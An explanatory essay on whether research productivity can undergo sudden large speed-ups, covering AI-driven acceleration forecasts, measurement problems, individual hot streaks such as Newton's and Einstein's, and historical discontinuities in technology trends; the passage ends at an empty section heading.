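# Can research productivity undergo sudden large accelerations?

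## What would it mean for a year of research to yield more than a career?

Research productivity is the progress research makes per unit of effort. Economists have long studied it to explain economic growth, and much of their evidence suggests that it falls as a field advances, with each further advance taking more people and money. In the past few years, the heads of AI companies have predicted that AI will nonetheless make progress many times faster. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, raised the prospect of "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote that he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. It is hard to judge such predictions, or to tell whether they have begun to come true, without first defining a year's worth of research.

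### The quantities

Research input is the people, machines and money that go into research, adjusted for quality. To put a number on it, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of "effective researchers" that the money could hire. The rate of progress is how fast the thing under study improves per year, whether that thing is a chip, a crop or a survival rate. Research productivity links the two:

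rate of progress = research productivity × research input

The speed-up factor is the new rate of progress divided by the old one. A factor of 10 means that one year yields as much progress as ten years did before.

Suppose ten researchers raise the capacity of a battery by 5% a year. Later the field has 400 researchers, and capacity rises by 20% a year. The speed-up factor is 4, and the field probably publishes forty times as many papers. But each researcher used to account for half a percentage point of improvement a year and now accounts for a twentieth of a point, so research productivity has fallen tenfold. Research productivity also fell in computer chips, though progress there did not speed up. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades (Moore's law), but according to the published version of Bloom and colleagues' paper (2020), each doubling now takes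 more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Measured research productivity depends on whether AI researchers count as research input. If a laboratory runs a hundred thousand of them and counts them as input, its productivity could stay flat or fall even if it makes far more discoveries. If it counts only its human staff, the same discoveries would appear as an enormous rise in output per person. Altman uses the per-human measure when he reports that scientists call themselves two or three times more productive than before AI. The speed-up factor avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on how fast the field advances.

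### Three thresholds: 10, 40 and 480

If a career lasts 40 years, research has to go 40 times as fast for one year to match it, and 480 times as fast for one month to match it. The "century in a decade" prediction in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) requires only a 10-fold speed-up, as does Amodei's prediction. Altman's decade in a month would require a 120-fold speed-up.

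The table applies the thresholds to chip density and the productivity of the whole economy, which have both grown fairly steadily. It uses a doubling every two years for chip density and, for productivity, the 1.25% a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse take as the normal pace.

| Speed-up factor | Equivalent | Chip density | Economic productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a century in a decade | 32-fold in a year | up 13% in a year |
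| 40 | a career in a year | about a million-fold in a year | up 64% in a year |
| 480 | a career in a month | about a million-fold in a month | up 64% in a month |

All of this assumes that a year of progress in chips should be measured as a percentage increase. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends heavily on that assumption. On the same data, research productivity in chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number. The speed-up factor depends on the same assumption. If we count progress in transistors added per year, the factor for a chip industry that keeps doubling on schedule passes 40 in about eleven years and 480 in about eighteen, although the doubling time hasn't changed.

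The sensible remedy is to use whatever scale makes past progress steady, then look for a break in the slope. Guzey and colleagues object to this practice in Bloom and colleagues' work, which measures progress in chips by percentage improvement and in medicine by years of life saved. They argue that if the output of ideas is constant by definition, measured research productivity can only reflect the number of researchers. This is a serious objection to claims about whether ideas are getting scarcer, but a much weaker one to a search for sudden jumps, since a jump is by definition a departure from the earlier trend.

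### Whose year, and whose career?

"More than a career in a year" can compare a person's output with their own past output, a field's output with its past output, or the output of a workforce of machines with that of one human working life. People switch between these comparisons, even though the results differ by many orders of magnitude.

Evidence about individuals is mostly self-reported. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed engineers and researchers, who estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they remembered an earlier METR experiment in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. It is also unclear what these estimates measure. Anthropic's staff put the gain at 4 in a March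 2026 survey, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one precise reading, which is that the company would value the AI as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now. A company whose staff did four times the work would not necessarily progress four times as fast, because experiments also need computing power.

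Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, works out how much smaller the resulting gain in research progress might be. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, then in the simplest economic model a researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.8. Labour is only one input to AI research. If it enters with an exponent of 0.55, as one estimate suggests, the company's research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 2.8 to the power 0.55, or about 1.8.

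So 8 times as much code yields only 1.8 times as much progress, and even that may be too high. AI may write longer code for the same function. Researchers may also produce things they would never have bothered to write by hand, or use the tools because they enjoy them. If the code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, which Kwa calls a "sketchy" central estimate, the gain per researcher drops to around 2. Other errors make the estimate too low, since AI surely helps with some work besides coding. Kwa settles on about 2.5 per researcher, and others at METR disagree. The formula also suggests that the thresholds are far away. With computing power held fixed, researchers would have to be about 66 times as productive as before for the company to progress 10 times as fast. The model isn't reliable that far outside the range of the data, but the result is a reason not to assume that a large gain for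 individual researchers means a large gain for the field.

A good definition for a field has to name the old period, the new period and the unit. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) names all three when it asks forecasters about a tripled pace, in which the progress that took a year between 2018 and 2024 happens every four months for some two-year period before 2029. The unit is "effective compute", which is how many times more computing power a team would have needed to match the newer model using only the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt.

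Comparing machines with human careers produces spectacular figures. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes that proteins fold into, and researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 150 million years of work, or nearly four million 40-year careers. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for the system, speaks of a billion years of PhD time. Blekhman quotes his figure with some scepticism in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026). The two estimates differ about sevenfold, which suggests that they are very rough.

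Even taken at face value, the AlphaFold figures describe only one step of biology. If one year yielded as many protein structures as 80 years at the earlier pace, structure determination would clear the 40-year threshold, but nobody claims that biology as a whole went 80 times faster that year. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves note that AlphaFold mainly outputs the final shape, while experiments also reveal details that matter for drugs.

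A large enough group of researchers can do a career's worth of research in a year without any new technology. A department of forty people does so every year. The world has roughly ten million working researchers, so humanity already completes a career's worth of research about every two minutes. A million AI researchers, each as good and as fast as a human one, would do 25,000 careers' worth of work a year but raise the world's research input by only a tenth. The rate of progress would probably rise by less than a tenth, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for duplication and for diminishing returns, meaning that further progress tends to need more input as a field advances. They calculate that research input would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that decade.

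### One-off gains and backlogs

Speed-ups also differ in how long they last. A level gain adds to the stock of knowledge once, after which the old pace resumes, while a growth gain keeps the rate of progress higher. Suppose a field advances by one unit a year. If it advances by 40 units in one year and then returns to its old pace, it has had a level gain that meets the threshold for a career in a year. If its pace instead doubles permanently, it never comes near any of the thresholds, but its total progress matches that of the first case after 39 years and exceeds it from then on.

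Real data can show both a jump and a steeper trend. Epoch AI, a research institute, found acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined. Across those three, the best fit came from separate straight lines for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and for other models. The reasoning models show a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of the other models. Epoch AI warns that several other curves fit individual measures about as well, so it is uncertain how much of the acceleration is a jump and how much is a steeper trend.

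Many level gains come from clearing a backlog of problems that existing methods could solve but nobody had found time for. If a field has 400 easy open problems and usually solves ten a year, a machine that solves all 400 in one year speeds up the field by a factor of 40 for that year only, and may leave it no closer to solving its hard problems.

Software security may be going through something similar. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. That is about eleven times the earlier pace, above the threshold of 10. But code contains a stock of old mistakes, and it is hard to tell from the count whether AI is using up that stock or has permanently improved the search for flaws. METR also quotes an extreme forecast by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki that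 about 99% of current questions in mathematics will have answers by the end of 2026. Naskręcki adds that people will ask new questions but explicitly excludes them, so the forecast covers only the existing backlog.

Amodei argues that someone clever enough to make the right connections could make hundreds of major discoveries in biology. He points out that biologists knew of CRISPR as a feature of bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. A backlog like that could still feed fast progress for years. We could distinguish this from a lasting change of pace by watching what happens to the problems people pose afterwards.

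### What to count

Paper counts are the easiest measure of research output to collect and probably the worst. New combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but METR, which collected the figures, says they do not measure discoveries. As Blekhman points out, AI makes papers easier to write without making knowledge easier to produce. Counts per author can also rise without any increase in the number of papers. If five people who each wrote one paper alone start adding each other's names, each now has five papers, but the field still has five. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that output per author on arXiv had grown since November 2022 mostly through larger teams, and that papers did not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems.

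Citations give some indication of a paper's worth because they record what other researchers used. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, built an index of how much order citations impose on a body of papers and applied it to 213 million publications. The number of papers grew exponentially, while the index rose almost linearly, with changes of slope around major breakthroughs. The index is new and doesn't account for the papers' content. Older citation measures can conflict with one another. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, compared two, novelty and disruption, across 41 million papers. Novelty is higher for papers that cite unusual combinations of journals, and disruption is higher for papers that later authors cite in place of their predecessors. The two are negatively correlated, so a field could look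 more innovative by one measure and less innovative by the other. Citations also take years to accumulate, so they are nearly useless for detecting a jump in productivity that began last year.

Counting solved problems comes closer to what people mean by discovery. But problems differ enormously in importance, and the famous lists are too short to yield a rate. METR finds dated solutions for only twelve entries from the list that David Hilbert drew up in 1900. With longer lists, a high count may partly reflect people clearing a backlog. Another measure is how long problems stay open. Kang and colleagues found no significant change in this for 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960. But if mathematicians suddenly settled dozens of century-old conjectures, the average time to proof would rise even though research had sped up.

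Performance measures are better wherever they exist. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 points a year on the standard rating scale since 2013. Every version plays the same opponent on the same machine, so a change of pace should be visible. As of August 2026, METR had found no such change for Stockfish and no clear one in six other public series on the efficiency of algorithms. These measures exist mainly where results are easy to check, which leaves out most of science, and companies may keep their best improvements secret. Some series also have a floor. The exponent that describes how quickly the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size cannot go below 2. Six improvements since 2010 have lowered the record only from 2.3737 to 2.3713, so brilliant work could barely change this measure.

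The broadest measure is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. It captures what research is worth to people outside the field, but also much that has nothing to do with research. Bloom and colleagues concede that some of its growth may come from moving workers and capital to better uses. Guzey and colleagues reject it as a measure of innovation, and an essay in the magazine Asterisk disputes the inference that ideas are scarcer because economic growth is slow. Total factor productivity also lags behind advances in technology. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains appeared only in the late 1990s. With a similar lag, a jump in research that began in 2026 would not show up in total factor productivity until the late 2030s.

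## Do individual researchers have sudden bursts of productivity?

If research can ever yield a career's worth of results in a year, the career of a single person seems the easiest place to look for a precedent. Researchers certainly differ enough from one another to make it seem possible. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers each of several thousand chemists had published. The number of authors fell roughly with the square of the number of papers. In its general form, Lotka's law is

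share of authors with x papers = C / xᵃ

where a is close to 2 and C is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If a is exactly 2, C is 6/π², or about 0.61. Then 61% of authors write one paper, 15% write two, and 0.6% write ten.

*Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law* (Smolinsky, 2015) reanalyzes Lotka's data, which cover 6,891 senior authors in the index *Chemical Abstracts* from 1907 to 1916. The most prolific had 346 papers, or one every ten or eleven days for a decade. If the inverse-square law held exactly up to 346 papers, 6% of the authors would have written more than half of the papers. The real fit is somewhat worse. Lotka left out the most prolific authors when he fitted his curve, and Bensman and Smolinsky (2017) point out that modern statisticians consider his method unreliable. Smolinsky got a significantly better fit from a curve that falls faster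 at the high end, so extremely prolific authors are rarer than the inverse-square law implies.

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley found that some laboratory staff published at least fifty times as fast as others, and that the logarithm of the publication rate roughly followed a bell curve. He proposed that output is the product of many independent factors, which would produce this pattern. He listed eight for a scientific paper, including finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write up, and profiting from criticism. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight would produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much, while someone 10% better at each would produce only about 2.1 times as much. Large differences in output therefore don't require large differences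 in any one ability. But a 50% gain in a single factor raises output by at most 50%, and by less if another step is a bottleneck.

Lotka and Shockley both compared researchers with each other. A chemist who publishes fifty times as much as a colleague may have done so at a steady pace for decades, so finding bursts requires comparing each researcher's output with their own earlier output.

### Newton in 1665–66 and Einstein in 1905

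The two standard examples are Isaac Newton's plague years and Albert Einstein's 1905, each often called an *annus mirabilis*, or marvellous year. Plague closed the University of Cambridge in the summer of 1665, and Newton, aged 22, went home to Lincolnshire. Much later he wrote that in 1665 and 1666 he had found his method of infinite series, calculus and the theory of colours, and had compared the force that keeps the Moon in its orbit with gravity on Earth.

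In *Newton, Sir Isaac*, Westfall (2004) checks this account against the manuscripts. The part about mathematics is the best supported. Newton began to study mathematics seriously in 1664, mastered the existing work within about a year, and by November 1665 had solved the main problems he was working on. He then set mathematics aside for six months. By October 1666 he had written a general treatise that made him, in Westfall's judgement, Europe's leading mathematician, although nobody else knew of it.

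The physics was much less complete. Newton had grasped that white light is a mixture of rays, but he still thought largely in terms of two colours and did not give the theory its final form until 1669. His calculation about the Moon was even less finished. He compared the Moon's tendency to fly outwards with gravity at the Earth's surface and got a ratio of 1 to somewhat more than 4,000. He put the Moon sixty Earth radii away, so an inverse-square law would have given 1 to 3,600. The paper did not mention an attraction between bodies. In a list of myths about Newton, Oxford University Press dates the step to universal gravitation some twenty years later.

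The burst also started before the plague. *Anni Mirabiles* (2015), a chapter of Westfall's biography of Newton, counts the marvellous years from 1664. Newton dated the binomial expansion, a way to write expressions such as square roots as infinite sums, to the winter of 1664–65. According to Westfall, all the investigations began in Cambridge, where Newton had the books he needed, and the manuscripts show no marked break when he moved home. A year of undisturbed isolation therefore does not explain the discoveries.

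Einstein is the better example of a burst, because he finished what he started. Times Higher Education's *How one man changed the universe in one year* (2005) counts five ground-breaking papers between March and September 1905, when Einstein was 26. Rynasiewicz and Renn's *The Turning Point for Einstein's Annus Mirabilis* singles out three of these, on light quanta, Brownian motion (the jiggling of small particles in a fluid) and special relativity. Rynasiewicz and Renn think the three papers' origins are probably linked. If so, the burst may have been more the result of one long effort than a series of separate lucky discoveries.

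Norton, a historian of science, describes the work behind Einstein's discoveries as complicated and typically spanning years, with rare moments of insight that depended on painstaking preparation. Publication dates show when work was finished, so estimates based on them can overstate a speed-up. Suppose that the papers of 1905 rested on eight years of earlier thought. Crediting everything to the six months of publication would make Einstein's rate of progress look 17 times as high as spreading the same results over all eight and a half years. His major work also continued after 1905, since he did not complete general relativity until 1915.

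### When the best work comes

Newton and Einstein are famous because they were extreme, so we can learn little from them about how common bursts are. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years. They measured each paper's impact by its citations over the following ten years and asked when in a career the most-cited paper appears.

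Most physicists published their most-cited paper in the first two decades of their careers because they wrote more papers then, not because they did better work when they were young. Sinatra and colleagues tested this by keeping each person's publication dates and shuffling the citation counts among that person's papers. The shuffled careers peaked at the same time as the real ones. A person's most-cited paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. The same rule held in six other disciplines.

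They explain the citations of a paper as a product, as Shockley did with the number of papers:

impact = Q × p

Here p is the luck of the project, which varies from paper to paper, and Q is a personal factor that stays roughly constant through a career. Luck varies more than Q does: based on the reported variances, a project one standard deviation luckier than average gets about 2.6 times the citations, while a scientist one standard deviation higher in Q gets about 1.6 times. Under this model, a scientist can write a single brilliant paper without a burst of ability, because the distribution of luck is so skewed that anyone will occasionally have a very lucky project.

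Q may not measure talent at all. Scientists often copy references from the papers they read, so papers with many citations tend to collect more. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that an extended version of a model based on this copying could also explain why some scientists have many highly cited papers. The sample is also limited mainly to people who stayed in research for two decades, although the best paper's position in a career was still random when the team relaxed that condition.

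*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, including Sinatra, 2017) found that a scientist's top three papers tend to come in bursts rather than fall entirely at random, a pattern the earlier analysis had missed. It examined 20,040 scientists, along with several thousand artists and film directors. Each of the three papers could fall anywhere in the sequence of a scientist's publications, but the two most-cited were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as in careers whose order the researchers had shuffled.

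A simple model reproduces this. Each scientist has a typical level of impact, rises to a higher level at a random moment, stays there for a few years and then drops back. Because the start is random, the position of the best paper also looks random, which reconciles the two results. When the researchers fitted the model to real careers, they found the following for scientists:

| Feature of hot streaks | Finding |
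|---|---|
| Scientists with at least one | 90% |
| Of those, scientists with only one | 68% |
| Most common length | 3.7 years |
| Median length | 4.8 years |
| Median share of the career | 20% |
| Change in number of papers | none detectable |

The 90% figure may be too high, because any uneven record has a best stretch, and a model that allows for a streak may sometimes fit one to chance variation. The comparison with shuffled careers is stronger evidence that the clustering is real, though it doesn't show how many people have a streak.

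It is also unclear whether the work itself is better. Highly cited papers could cluster because one famous paper draws readers to others the researcher wrote around the same time. Liu and colleagues found that a researcher's second-biggest hit came before the biggest about as often as after it, which suggests that fame doesn't help only later papers. But it could still lead readers to slightly older ones. They also tested patterns that might point to a cause, such as a sudden start followed by a slow decline, which might occur if rivals gradually caught up with a good idea. None fit the data as well as a simple step up and back down, and they left the cause open.

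*Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) offers a partial clue to what starts a streak. It sorts each scientist's papers into topics by the references they share. Scientists tended to work on more topics than usual before a streak and on fewer once it began. Fenn, for example, worked on many topics before he focused on electrospray ionization, the technique that won him the Nobel Prize. A streak was 19.2% more likely than the baseline to begin when scientists explored many topics and then focused on a few, and less likely than the baseline when they did only one of these. The increase is modest, since a 10% chance would become about 12%. It is also a correlation, and scientists may narrow their work because they have already found something good.

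If a scientist publishes at a steady rate and papers from a hot streak get four times as many citations as the rest, a streak lasting a fifth of the career accounts for half of its citations. With any larger ratio, it accounts for most of them. For one year of a 40-year career to outweigh the other 39 combined at the same steady rate, its papers would need more than 39 times the usual impact. Einstein's 1905 might meet that standard if we left out general relativity. An ordinary hot streak probably falls far short, because it lasts several years and brings no extra papers.

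### From one person to a field

One person's spectacular year barely changes the pace of a large field. If one of a thousand equally productive researchers becomes 40 times as productive for a year, the field's output rises by 3.9%. Ordinary hot streaks raise output even less, because the field's usual pace already includes them. They start at random times and take up about a fifth of a career, so roughly a fifth of scientists are having one at any moment.

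Researchers spend a fifth of their time in hot streaks. If work done in a streak is worth four times as much as other work, the field now averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 units per researcher. Putting everyone in a streak permanently would raise that to 4, a speed-up factor of 2.5. The factor cannot exceed 5 however good the streaks are, because going from a fifth of the time to all of it would multiply the output from streaks by only 5. This rough calculation treats citations as a measure of progress and assumes that contributions add up. It also assumes that there would be enough good discoveries for everyone to make at once, which the history of simultaneous discovery makes doubtful.

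Newton's burst of mathematical work put him about a decade ahead of anyone else but did little to speed up European mathematics at the time, because he had not published it. In 1669 Isaac Barrow, who then held the Cambridge chair of mathematics, received a book by Nicholas Mercator and saw how closely it matched one case of Newton's binomial expansion. Newton wrote a tract in response, but it was not printed until the eighteenth century. He had still published none of his work when Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed his own calculus in the autumn of 1675, ten years after Newton.

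The sociologist Robert Merton argued from such cases that discoveries become more or less inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. He collected 264 multiple discoveries, findings that two or more people made independently, and the psychologist Dean Simonton later collected 1,434. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched citation data for many more. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that also scored high on disruption and counted two papers as versions of one breakthrough if both displaced the same predecessor in later citations. They conclude that breakthroughs typically come in multiples.

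Their method probably counts too many simultaneous discoveries, because two papers can displace the same predecessor and still make different discoveries. One of their convincing examples is the proof that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in formal logic, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reached independently in 1936. The double helix of DNA is a weaker example. They credit it separately to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling and to James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data, so the two groups were hardly independent.

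A more basic limitation of lists of multiples is that they leave out discoveries made only once, so they cannot show what share of all discoveries was inevitable. But they also miss everyone who was close to a result and stopped when someone else published it. Li and colleagues found another sign that researchers influence one another. If many people each had a small, independent chance of making a given discovery, the number who made it would follow a Poisson distribution, in which large groups are very rare. Merton's and Simonton's lists, the citation data and a set of 880 cases from a database of protein structures all contain more large groups than that. Some problems evidently attract many researchers, perhaps because a new result or method has just made those problems solvable.

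When several people are close to the same discovery, the first to make it saves the field only the time the next person would have needed to get there. That could be ten years, as with calculus, or a few months. A researcher who makes five such discoveries in one year may have done a career's worth of work and still leave the field only slightly ahead of where it would have been a few years later without that work. Those five discoveries are also no longer available to the next researcher, which may be one reason bursts end.

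## Has the pace of a whole field ever jumped?

If one brilliant researcher barely changes the pace of a large field, a jump in that pace has to come from something that reaches many researchers at once, such as a new class of materials or a sudden, large increase in funding. The broadest search for such jumps is the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Katja Grace and colleagues kept adding cases until 2020 to learn how often technologies leap ahead of their past trends.

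### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers began with inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They then looked for a measure with historical data, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day. They extrapolated its earlier trend and calculated how many years early each new record came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old pace, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the new record came 95 years early.

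Such figures convert easily into speed-up factors. If a record comes D years early, and T years after the previous record, then

speed-up factor = 1 + D / T

In the example, this gives 1 + 95/5, or 20. A record that comes 100 years early exceeds the threshold of 40 only if the previous record is less than about two and a half years old. If the previous record is a century old, the factor is 2.

Across 38 trends in about 21 areas, the researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them of at least a century. Often the earlier trend was so irregular that a jump meant little. They judged only 14 of the 39 to be clear breaks, and ten events account for all 14. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

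- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC (height of structures)
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 (size of ships)
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 (speed of a short message)
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece, 1918 (altitude)
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 (speed of crossing)
- the George Washington Bridge, 1931 (length of span)
- nuclear weapons, 1945 (energy per weight of explosive)
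- the first intercontinental missile, 1957 (speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic)
- a ceramic superconductor, 1987 (temperature)

About a third of the trends contained at least one clear jump of a century or more. On average, a trend had one roughly every thousand years, and these jumps accounted for 14% of its total progress.

Technology in general probably jumps less often than this, because the researchers chose cases where they expected jumps. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that they paid rewards of $50 to $500 for strong historical examples. They therefore treat their results as a loose upper bound, although they may also have missed jumps in trends that they followed for only a short period. The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship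 size. But the growth of the warships used for the earlier trend was accelerating, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

A measure of progress can also jump when the pace of the research behind it does not. Aeroplanes steadily gained speed and range from 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919, so their earlier progress did not count towards the record for the fastest crossing. Once they had the range, sixteen years of improvement in speed entered the record at once, putting it 351 years ahead of the trend set by ships.

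### Explosives and superconductors

Nuclear weapons are a common example of sudden progress. Over about a thousand years, chemists had improved explosives from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 released about 4,500 times as much energy as its own weight in TNT. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, this was about 7,000 years ahead of the exponential trend, and more than 3,000 years ahead on other readings of the early data.

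The size of that jump reflects physics more than the pace of research. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so the first working bomb was bound to break the record by an enormous margin, however long it took to develop. Explosive energy also did not become cheaper at first. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,000 a ton in 1920. The nuclear bombs built by 1946 cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, or $111,000 with development included. The comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb, but there is no sign of a jump in explosive energy per dollar.

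Superconductors are better evidence of a jump in research itself. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and physicists have long looked for ones that work at higher temperatures. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* shows the record rising slowly from about 4 kelvin in 1911 and still below 30 in the mid-1980s. The accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much higher. Then in 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin, which set off a search through similar materials. Including that discovery, the record had risen by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year since 1911. In 1987 a similar material worked at 93 kelvin, 140 years ahead of that trend, and by 1993 the record was above 130.

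AI Impacts puts the pace after 1986 at 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the earlier pace. But it fits a single line to all the later data, and progress was much less even than that. At ordinary pressure, the 1993 record of 133 kelvin stood until 2026. James (2026) reports in *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record* that physicists at the University of Houston then reached 151 kelvin by squeezing the same material and quickly releasing the pressure. A gain of 18 kelvin in 33 years is 0.55 kelvin a year, close to the average pace up to 1986. At ordinary pressure, then, the ceramics brought a large level gain, spread over about seven years, and little lasting growth gain.

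Other jumps did mark the start of a faster trend. Grace counted 15 trends in which the pace changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. This was a quick check rather than a careful test. The longest-lasting example is the peak intensity of artificial light, the subject of AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity*. Between 424 BC and 1943 it grew by at most about 0.4% a year. Then scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, used explosives to make argon gas flash, and from 1960 lasers went much further. By 2008 the best lasers were 16 orders of magnitude more intense than the argon flash, which works out at growth of about 76% a year. (AI Impacts gives the average as 190% a year, but that would have produced 30 orders of magnitude.)

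Even then, the gains came in bursts. AI Impacts notes that light intensity did not rise for 17 years from 1943 or for 19 years from 1976. Few people had been trying to raise it, and Charles Townes, one of the inventors of the laser, thought the laser could have been built by 1930. The slow trend before 1943 may therefore reflect a lack of interest as much as a lack of ability, so the later speed-up may look larger than it would in a field where people had been trying hard all along.

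### Bursts and plateaus in ordinary research

The cases above are famous or extreme. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studied more ordinary progress and counted failures as well as records. It covers 6.8 million solutions to 6,700 tasks in nine domains. Four are scientific: superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks and contests in computational biomedicine. Three are programming and data-science contests, and the other two are Formula 1 racing and a laboratory experiment in which people took turns improving a wheel. Every attempt has a score, so it is clear which ones broke the record.

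In all nine domains, records come in bursts separated by long plateaus. The number of attempts until the next record has a heavy-tailed distribution, so most attempts occur during a few very long plateaus. The probability of waiting w attempts falls roughly as 1/w² to 1/w³.

In real domains, records also accumulate more slowly than attempts, but faster than they would if every attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution. In that case, the hundredth attempt would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth a 1 in 1,000 chance, so a thousand attempts would yield about 7 records and a million only about 14. If every attempt instead had the same chance of setting a record, a million attempts would yield a thousand times as many records as a thousand attempts.

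Finally, bursts of records lead to more bursts, and the longer a task has gone without a record, the longer the next one is likely to take. Early luck therefore doesn't average out. If records were independent, the variance in their number would be no larger than the average number, but in the data it grows roughly with the square of the average. Two tasks in the same domain can end up with very different numbers of records, and past averages are a poor guide to how either will go.

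Yin and Wang explain all this with a simple model. A solution consists of many components, each with its own score. Sometimes an innovator starts again and draws new scores for every component, which Yin and Wang call a radical reset. Otherwise the innovator takes the best existing solution and keeps trying new versions of one component until one beats the old version, then moves on to the next component. They call this incremental refinement. A component that has had little attention is easy to improve, so one success often leads quickly to another, but a component that already has a high score can take many attempts to improve.

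If there have been n attempts in all, and Q since the last record, the chance that the next record takes at least w more attempts is approximately

P(wait ≥ w) ≈ 1/(1 + w/n) × 1/(1 + w/Q)

The first term is the chance that no radical reset succeeds in that time, and the second is the chance that no refinement does. When n is much larger than Q, the first term is close to 1. In that case, a task that has gone 10 attempts without a record has about an even chance of getting one in the next 10, while a task that has gone 1,000 attempts needs another 1,000 for the same chance. The total number of records grows as n divided by its logarithm, so going from a thousand attempts to a million yields about 500 times as many. To a first approximation, these results don't depend on how often people choose resets over refinements, as long as they make some refinements.

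The model also implies that records should come faster when everyone can see the best solution so far. One series of programming contests allows a test of this, because the organisers switched from showing all solutions immediately to hiding them for the first two days. Record-breaking solutions were about 2.3 times as frequent when contestants could see each other's work. This is a rare direct estimate of how much changing the way people share research can speed it up, and it is well below tenfold.

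About 85% of the attempts come from a single website, Kaggle, which runs data-science contests. Unlike most scientific questions, all the tasks have a fixed scoring rule, and any improvement counts as a record, however small. The analysis also measures time in attempts rather than years. If ten times as many people joined a contest, records would come almost ten times as fast by the calendar without changing the patterns Yin and Wang describe. Still, their results suggest caution about declaring a new era of research after a run of records, because such runs are normal even when the pace of progress hasn't changed.

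### Why large efforts might progress smoothly

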